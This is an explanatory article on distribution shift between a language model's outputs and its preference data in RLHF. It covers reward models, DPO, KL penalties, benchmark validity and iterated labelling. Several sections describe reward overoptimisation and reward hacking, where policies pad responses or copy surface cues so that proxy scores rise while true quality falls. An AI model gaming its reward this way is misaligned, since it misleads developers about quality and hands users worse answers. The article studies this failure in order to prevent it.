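# Distribution shift between a language model's outputs and its preference data

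## What is the gap between a model's outputs and its preference data?

Preference-based alignment methods train language models on people's choices between responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and thousands of these choices train the model to produce the kind of response that people picked. The best-known of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), drew wide attention when ChatGPT was released in 2022. It suits tasks where most people can compare two responses but hardly anyone could write a formula for a good one, such as giving advice to a nervous speaker.

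Preference data records people's choices between responses that some model wrote earlier. Training changes the model, and its responses drift away from the ones that people compared. Machine-learning researchers call this a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it has to work on. The shift does harm because a second model, rather than people, scores the new responses. That model was fitted to the old choices, so its scores become less reliable as the responses change. Past some point, a higher score no longer means a better response, a failure called overoptimisation.

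Preference training is one of several methods developers now use to finish training a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) distinguishes it from supervised training on example responses and from reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. The gap arises in preference training because the score comes from a model fitted to preference data, whereas a program that checks an arithmetic answer works equally well on old and new responses.

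### Preference training step by step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy, $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. Training usually has three steps.

The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Without this step, a model tends to continue a text when it should answer a question. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, before any such training. Given an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006, the model produced the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. InstructGPT, whose training method OpenAI largely reused for ChatGPT, is a well-documented example of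 the whole procedure. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and used SFT data covering some 13,000 prompts.

Next, people compare responses, normally ones sampled from the SFT model. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (the "loser"). To save time, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each of the roughly 33,000 prompts gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, since any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

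A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link between scores and choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that people pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Fitting the reward model consists of minimising the loss

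$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $D$ for the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over that set. If the model puts the winner two points ahead, the pair adds only 0.13 to the loss; if it puts the winner two points behind, the pair adds 2.13. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

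The last step changes the policy. Its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model, which now stays fixed. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier version of the policy, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

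$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The developer sets a positive number, $\beta$, that determines how heavily training penalizes a given divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty: it keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. InstructGPT's final step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, since the reward model did all the scoring.

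### Ways of updating the policy

A response is a string of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so the gradient of the score cannot be backpropagated through it to the policy. Policy-gradient methods instead sample a response from the current policy, score it, subtract the KL penalty, and compare the result with the policy's average for that prompt. The difference is the advantage, $A(x,y)$. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the direction of the update as the average of $A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which makes responses that did better than average more probable and the others less. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an extra network to predict the average and limits how far one update can move the policy. Group Relative Policy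 Optimization (GRPO) replaces that network by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing each with the group. Both methods learn from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current policy. Responses from any other source are off-policy.

Rejection sampling is much simpler. The developer samples $N$ responses to each prompt, scores them with the reward model, and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring one as though it were a human demonstration. The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) used $N = 4$ in its experiments. Some authors also use "rejection sampling" to mean choosing the best of several samples when answering, with no training afterwards.

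Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. It starts from a known property of the objective above. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy, in other words, is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss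 that contains nothing but the policy and the reference model. Let $\rho_\theta(y)$ stand for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, that is, how many times as probable the response is under the policy as under the reference model. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

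Minimising the DPO loss makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Training steps are larger on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and never samples from the policy during training.

### An example of preference data

Research on this problem often uses Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected it for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* from crowdworkers who held conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and chose one. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything that can be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task,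 or red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response. Training a harmless model on these comparisons therefore requires treating the worker's choice as the rejected response. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, instead describes the label as marking the more harmless response.

Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which supplied about 80% of the data, and the rest came from the freelance platform Upwork. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data collected. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and vetted them on the quality of their writing in the conversations, not on their labels. When its researchers later labelled a sample, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

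The comparisons fall into three batches, according to the model that wrote the responses:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness pairs | Red-teaming pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The project's first model, before any preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples (usually 16), as picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly over five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |
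| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The first model in the table behaved much like an ordinary language model prompted with sample dialogues of a good assistant. Nearly all the red-teaming pairs come from it, and none come from a model trained with RLHF. The red-teaming data therefore includes no human judgments of how an RLHF-trained policy responds to provocation, even though a developer would use the data to build such a policy. The helpfulness data has better coverage because Anthropic kept collecting it as its models changed.

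### The shift in numbers

Suppose that every response to some prompt is of kind A or kind B. A might be a short plain answer and B a long one with headings. The SFT model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. People label pairs of its responses, a reward model learns from the labels, and training moves the policy until it gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is

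$$0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx -0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36 \text{ nats}$$

The weights in this sum (0.2 and 0.8) are the new policy's probabilities, as in the penalty above. Weighting by the old policy's probabilities would give about 1.15. Training uses the new policy's probabilities partly because samples from the current policy are then enough to estimate the sum.

The gap is easier to understand from its effect on the pairs than from a figure in nats. If both responses in a pair come independently from the same model, the chance that both are B is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the SFT model and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under the trained policy.

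| Kind of pair | Share of the labelled data | Share of the pairs the policy now produces |
|---|---|---|
| Two A responses | 81% | 4% |
| One A, one B | 18% | 32% |
| Two B responses | 1% | 64% |

Out of 10,000 labelled pairs, about 8,100 help the reward model tell a good A from a bad A, 1,800 help it judge whether A or B is better, and only about 100 help it learn what makes one B better than another. But two B responses are now by far the most common pair, and further progress depends mostly on judging which of the two is better.

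A weak preference can cause a shift this large. The odds of B against A rose from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36. By the formula for the best policy, this requires B's score to exceed A's by $\beta \ln 36$, or about $3.6\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, for example, the difference is 0.36 points, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose B over A only 59% of the time. The shift raises the average score by 0.25 and adds a penalty of 0.1 × 1.36, or about 0.14, so it improves the training objective overall. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but any $\beta$ low enough for training to change the model noticeably also allows a gap between the model's outputs and its preference data.

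Ackermann and colleagues write the probability of a labelled pair as a product of four factors: the probability of the prompt, the policy's probability for the winner, its probability for the loser, and the probability that a person prefers the winner to the loser. Training the policy changes only the second and third factors. People's preferences stay the same, and in the simplest case so do the prompts. (InstructGPT's prompts changed slightly, because its reward model learned partly from prompts that contractors had written, while the final step used only prompts from OpenAI's customers.) Statisticians call this covariate shift: the inputs change, but the rule that connects inputs to labels does not. Old labels can therefore still be useful. In the example, a person's verdict on two A responses remains correct after the policy has moved on to B, although it is less relevant.

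Researchers noticed the problem as soon as they applied these methods to large language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles, with people choosing the best of four samples. They warned that if the trained policy ended up very different from the original model, "the reward model will suffer a large distributional shift". One purpose of their KL penalty was to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. Where that was not enough, they proposed continuing to collect labels on the current policy's responses throughout training. Later papers describe the problem in much the same way. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the reward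 model shapes the policy, which in turn determines the responses available for training the reward model. It classes the problem as tractable. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) still cites Ziegler and colleagues for what it describes as a common problem in RLHF.

The gap can also exist before preference training begins. Collecting preference data is expensive, so many developers reuse a public dataset whose responses came from somebody else's model. The experiments in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* used HH data to train Alpaca and LLaMA-2 models of 7 billion parameters, but the responses in that data came mostly from Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models. DPO has the same problem because it assumes that the reference model produced the pairs. When the model that produced them is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model on the preferred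 responses, so that it resembles the source of the data more closely.

### What counts as new annotation

The obvious remedy is to ask people to judge the new responses. This is slow and costly, and much of the later research tries to avoid it. Papers often describe their methods as needing no additional annotation, but the claim means different things in different papers.

A workable definition of new annotation is judgments by people or a stronger AI model on responses generated after the original round of labelling. The stronger model's judgments count because they add knowledge that neither the policy nor the old labels contain. Scores from the existing reward model and a policy's ratings of its own responses may be useful, but they don't count because no outside party has looked at the new text. Labels used only to evaluate the finished model don't count either.

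By this standard, the weekly data collection of Bai and colleagues is clearly new annotation. The method of Ackermann and colleagues requires neither new labels nor new samples, because it corrects the reward model using only the old pairs and the probabilities that the old and new policies give to those responses. The method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* falls between the two, since it adapts the reward model to new responses from the current policy but doesn't need them to be labeled.

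*Adversarial Preference Optimization* is harder to classify. According to its abstract, the method adapts "without any additional annotation", and nobody judges the policy's new responses. However, the method requires high-quality exemplar responses as targets, and training assumes that each exemplar is better than whatever the policy has written for the same prompt. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the exemplars for about 20,000 prompts. The paper acknowledges that such responses take far more annotation effort than pairwise comparisons. The method involves no new annotation under the definition above, but it draws on a model much stronger than the one being trained. A comparison with a method that had only the old preference pairs has to account for that.

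## Why do reward models fail on outputs unlike their training data?

A reward model can fit every label in its training data and still score other responses badly. Suppose, for example, that the true quality of a response of $L$ words is the smaller of $L$ and $400 - L$. Quality rises up to 200 words, while the response is adding useful content, and then falls, when it is adding only padding. All the labelled responses have between 50 and 150 words. Within that range quality equals length, so the linear reward model $r(L) = L$ fits the labels perfectly.

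| Length in words | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the line | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| True quality | 100 | 150 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

A policy trained to maximise this score starts with 100-word responses and improves at first. Its responses leave the labelled range at 150 words, but the shift does no harm yet because the score still matches quality up to 200 words. After that, each extra word raises the score by one point and lowers quality by one point. At 300 words, the score has tripled, but the responses are no better than at the start. The developer sees only the rising score, so they can't tell that quality has fallen.

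Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use much the same example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In a footnote, they report seeing policies trained in the InstructGPT setting give very long answers where a short one would have been better. Length is an easy cue for a reward model to learn from human choices. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), people often find complex answers hard to evaluate and treat length as a sign of thoroughness. Real labels may therefore overrate length even within the labelled range. In the worked example, the reward model fails even though all the labels are correct.

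### Why unlimited labels may not be enough

More labels on responses of 50 to 150 words would only confirm the straight line. Ackermann and colleagues turn this observation into a general argument. Let $\pi_1$ be the SFT model and $\pi_i$ the policy after some updates, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ be the reward model's average loss on labelled pairs of responses from $\pi$. As the number of labelled pairs from the SFT model grows, training approaches the parameters $\phi^\circ$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_1}$. But the next policy update depends on scores for the policy's own responses, so it needs the parameters $\phi^*$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}$. By the definition of a minimum,

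$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\phi^\circ) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\phi^*)$$

Equality is guaranteed only while $\pi_i$ is still the SFT model, which normally means at the first update. After that, the estimate generally converges to the wrong reward model, so the policy gradient is generally wrong too. Such an estimate is inconsistent, meaning its error does not shrink to zero as the data grows. Training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and updates.

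Suppose the reward model in the length example can represent only straight lines. For responses of 50 to 150 words, the best-fitting line has a slope of +1. Once the policy writes 250 to 350 words, true quality is $400 - L$ and the best-fitting line has a slope of −1. A gradient based on the first line then makes responses longer, which lowers their true quality.

The argument assumes that the true reward lies outside the model class, the set of functions the reward model can represent. If some setting of the parameters reproduced people's preferences exactly, that setting would minimise the loss on every policy's responses at once, and $\phi^\circ$ and $\phi^*$ could be the same. Overoptimisation would then be caused only by a shortage of data. A language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so unlimited samples from the SFT model would eventually cover every response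 and make the reward model correct everywhere.

That shortage could still be severe. A response that the SFT model produces once in a billion samples will almost certainly be missing from a dataset of 100,000 pairs. In the length example, even a reward model that could represent a rise followed by a fall could not locate the peak, because any peak at 150 words or more fits the labels equally well.

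Ackermann and colleagues state the assumption without testing it on human preferences, but it is plausible. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model has to compress the varied values of many people, in many contexts, into one number. If people disagree systematically, a single score cannot in general reproduce their combined choices. Both causes probably operate together. A larger reward model mainly addresses the first, while labels on responses closer to the current outputs address both. Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old labels, which targets the mismatch between $\phi^\circ$ and $\phi^*$.

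### The gold reward model experiment

Observing overoptimisation requires reliable judgements of thousands of responses at many stages of training. Instead of paying people for these judgements, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, working with GPT-3 models, used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs.

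The team next optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both scores. It used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The proxy score kept rising as the KL divergence from the initial policy grew. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

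$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. A larger $a$ makes the initial gain steeper, and a larger $b$ makes the decline start earlier. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results well when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

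Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error in the proxy could not produce the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is a response's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects for both quality and noise. If the two vary equally, half of any rise in the proxy score is a real gain in quality, so quality never goes down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where its scores no longer track the gold scores. They infer this from the shape of the curves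 and did not measure it directly.

The simulation simplifies human labelling. The gold model always gives the same output the same score, whereas human labellers often disagree. The gold model also shares an architecture with the proxies. The simulation leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they actually want, which Gao and colleagues consider its main limitation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which the reinforcement-learning formula also fits when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. A later study casts some doubt on the finding about policy size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the gold design to creative writing, using a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes for stories. Against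 one type of reward model, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best at the end of about 460 training steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Gao and colleagues measured the peak in KL divergence rather than steps, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the newer one suggests that a developer training a large policy has fewer steps before the decline begins.

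### How much can the error grow?

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive an upper limit on the gap between a policy's measured performance and its true performance. Performance here means reward minus the KL penalty, with rewards between 0 and 1. In outline, the bound is

$$\text{gap} \;\leq\; \text{sampling error} \;+\; C(\theta)\,\sqrt{E_{\text{train}}} \;+\; \text{clipping error}$$

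Sampling error arises because a developer can test only a limited number of prompts and responses, and it shrinks as that number grows. Developers also often cap extreme values when they estimate the KL penalty, to keep training stable. This causes clipping error, which testing on more prompts does not remove.

The middle term is the reward-shift error. $E_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of responses it was trained on. The coverage coefficient $C(\theta)$ limits how much that error can grow on the policy's responses. If the prompts stay the same and the reference model wrote the labelled responses, the definition amounts to

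$$C(\theta) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]}$$

For the earlier policy that moved from 10% to 80% B responses, the average ratio is 0.2 × (0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × (0.8/0.1), or about 6.4, so $C$ is about 2.5. A typical error of 0.05 on the labelled responses could therefore become an average error of up to 0.13 on the new ones. In the length example, the labelled data contains no 300-word responses, so the ratio is infinite and the bound does not apply. The reward model in that example had no training error but was wrong by 200 points.

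The bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful for a policy whose outputs have moved far from the preference data. The definition of $C$ implies that it is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At a KL divergence of 6 nats, $C$ is at least 20, so a typical training error of 0.05 allows an error of 1, which is the whole range of the reward. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter.

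Labelling more responses from the old source can reduce only $E_{\text{train}}$, and if the true reward lies outside the model class, even unlimited labels leave some error for $C$ to multiply. Labelling responses closer to the current policy's reduces $C$ itself, and even a modest share of them may reduce it substantially. If a tenth of the labelled responses came from the current policy, no response could be more than ten times as probable under the policy as in the labelled data, so $C$ could not exceed $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, however far the policy had moved from the reference model. Tang and colleagues don't derive a rule for dividing a labelling budget between reducing $E_{\text{train}}$ and reducing $C$. They show that $C$ is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses, which helps a developer work out whether a failure comes from new kinds of question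 or new kinds of answer.

### Do benchmarks predict training results?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of labeled responses. That accuracy doesn't account for how far the policy's outputs will move from that set. The straight line in the length example would score 100% on any benchmark made of responses between 50 and 150 words.

The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, had this weakness by 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the scores of the top reward models and the quality of the policies trained with them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four.

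Malik and colleagues then compared benchmark scores with results in use. The benchmark predicted performance with best-of-16 sampling well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models on tasks such as mathematics and coding. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on the test tasks before PPO.

| Reward model | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
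|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu models, trained on data including Tulu's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu models, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu models, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so their results can be compared only within each column. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but as rewards for PPO they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. A Tulu-based reward model that scored only 49.8 on the benchmark improved it by 6.1 points. Among the nine ordinary Tulu-based models, a 19-point gap in benchmark scores made almost no difference after PPO.

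Distribution shift partly explains these failures. Best-of-16 sampling can move the output distribution by at most about 1.8 nats, whereas PPO can move it much further. Tulu's preference data also includes responses from the Tulu SFT model, and the reward models trained only on Skywork data, which came from elsewhere, did worse. But one Llama-based reward model was trained on exactly the Tulu data and still produced a policy that scored only 56.4. Covering the policy's responses was therefore not enough, and the reward model's starting model also mattered. This is surprising because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model. The comparison includes only three Llama-based reward models and one starting policy, although the gap persisted when Malik and colleagues lowered the KL penalty.

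Reward model benchmarks can better predict a trained policy's results when they test the same skill as the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also used 17 reward models and the same starting policy, but trained it with GRPO. Scores on a benchmark of cultural awareness, the skill under test, explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained policies' results, compared with less than 10% for scores on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark.

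Generative reward models are language models that write out a verdict instead of returning a number. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately with two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which had scored almost the same on RewardBench 2 (88.5% and 87.9%). The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on outside tests while the other kept improving.

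Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' explanations of their choices. When RRM-32B picked the right response on RewardBench 2, its explanation failed to match a reference explanation 37% of the time, against 20% for Qwen3-14B. In an illustrative case, a judge correctly prefers a kind reply to an upset user, but only because the reply has bullet points. The same judge would wrongly favor a cold reply with bullet points, and a policy would learn to write such replies. The evidence is suggestive at best, since Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the policy, and the Tulu results indicate that this alone could matter.

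Raychev and colleagues used only Qwen3 models in their creative-writing experiments, so differences between model families cannot explain their results. They compared reward models that reason before giving a verdict with ones that answer at once. The reasoning models were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but the policies trained with them reached a lower peak score in 7 of 8 matched comparisons. Within a single reasoning model's training run, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The gold model used to score the policies also answered at once, which may have biased its scores towards policies trained with that type of reward model. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two sets of policies, it chose the story from the answer-at-once side in 42, close to an even split.

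A very low benchmark score is still a good reason to reject a reward model, as the deliberately bad ones in Malik and colleagues' table show. Above that level, a difference of a few points in accuracy is a weak reason to choose one reward model over another. A short training run with an independent check on the results is much more informative.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

How well a KL penalty keeps the policy within the reward model's reliable range depends on the penalty's strength, $\beta$. In the length example, suppose the SFT model's response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 25, so about 95% fall between 50 and 150. With the straight-line score, the best policy under the penalty has the same distribution shifted towards longer responses by an amount inversely proportional to $\beta$. Shifting the mean to 200 words,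 the true optimum, takes a KL divergence of 8 nats. Halving $\beta$ from there shifts the mean to 300 words, at 32 nats, and removes all of the improvement. The developer cannot use the labels to choose $\beta$ because they contain no information about where quality peaks.

A KL penalty does not correct the reward model's mistakes. When Gao and colleagues added one to PPO, the proxy score at any given KL divergence rose, but the gold score stayed the same. The penalty worked like stopping training early, because the policy followed the same gold-score curve but stopped sooner. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

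KL divergence is also a crude measure of risk. Suppose a policy raises the probability of some unusual kind of response from 0.1%, its share of the labelled responses, to 5%. The divergence is only about 0.15 nats, so if the reward model overrates these responses, the penalty will do little to prevent the change. Harmless rewording can increase the divergence considerably without affecting quality.

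A stronger penalty is not always safer, because it can give up most of the available improvement. Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.1 down to 0.002 while training policies on fresh pairs that a reward model had judged. The gold model rated stories from the weakest penalty highest, with a peak of 1,122 on a chess-style scale, against 357 for the strongest. Even with the weakest penalty, the policy moved less than 1 nat, so these runs may have ended well before any decline.

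The right limit on KL divergence also depends on how much preference data the developer has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theory, the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Raising $K$ above $\log M$ brings no additional benefit and risks overoptimisation.

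In their experiments, the number of comparisons $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. The square root of $\log M$ accounted for 99% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak gold score, though $\log M$ itself fitted almost equally well. These tests selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, without policy training or human labels. If the result carries over to real training, extra labels of the old kind would only slightly increase the KL divergence that the data can support. Doubling it would require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

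## Does collecting new labels each round close the gap?

New labels on the current policy's responses narrow the gap, but the next round of training moves the policy away from them again. In the procedure usually called iterated or online RLHF, people compare responses from the current policy, the developer retrains the reward model with the new comparisons, and training against it produces the policy for the next round. (In some methods the model labels its own responses instead.)

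In the earlier example of A and B responses, only about 100 of 10,000 labelled pairs compared one B with another. Labelling 10,000 more pairs from the trained policy would raise that number to about 6,500.

### From continuous labelling to weekly batches

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously while the policy was training. Their largest summarisation runs used 60,000 labels. They retrained the reward model 19 times, each from scratch on all the labels collected so far, and paused training whenever the labellers fell behind schedule. For comparison, they trained another policy using 60,000 labels on only the original model's responses. Labellers preferred the continuously updated policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% of news articles. When the task was to continue a story in a given style, 5,000 labels worked equally well whether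 they were collected continuously or only on the original model's responses, perhaps because style takes little data to learn.

Continuous labelling was hard to run because a bug in any part of the system stopped all of it. Also, by the time the labelling company noticed a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's choices. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead: collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, and then collect more labels.

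Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected new labels each round. They had found that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where examples were scarce, and a policy trained to score highly is a good source of more of them. They trained a new policy each round instead of continuing to train the old one. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they also showed crowdworkers responses from several versions of the policy at once.

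A further experiment tested whether the benefit came only from having more labels. It compared two policies trained for helpfulness on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set contained only responses from the project's first model, and the other was an even mix of all three batches of helpfulness data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix. But a third of the mix came from best-of-several sampling, so the experiment does not isolate the value of labelling an RLHF policy's own responses.

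Meta's effort was much larger. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on its open chat model, describes 14 weekly batches totalling 1,418,091 comparisons, from 5,561 in the first week to 249,356 in the last. Meta used them to train five successive RLHF versions. Before each new round, it gathered labels on the latest model's responses, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on kinds of responses it wasn't trained on. It also kept about 1.5 million public comparisons in the mix and saw no harm from them. The third RLHF version was trained only on samples from the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta corrected such losses by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the policy's training data.

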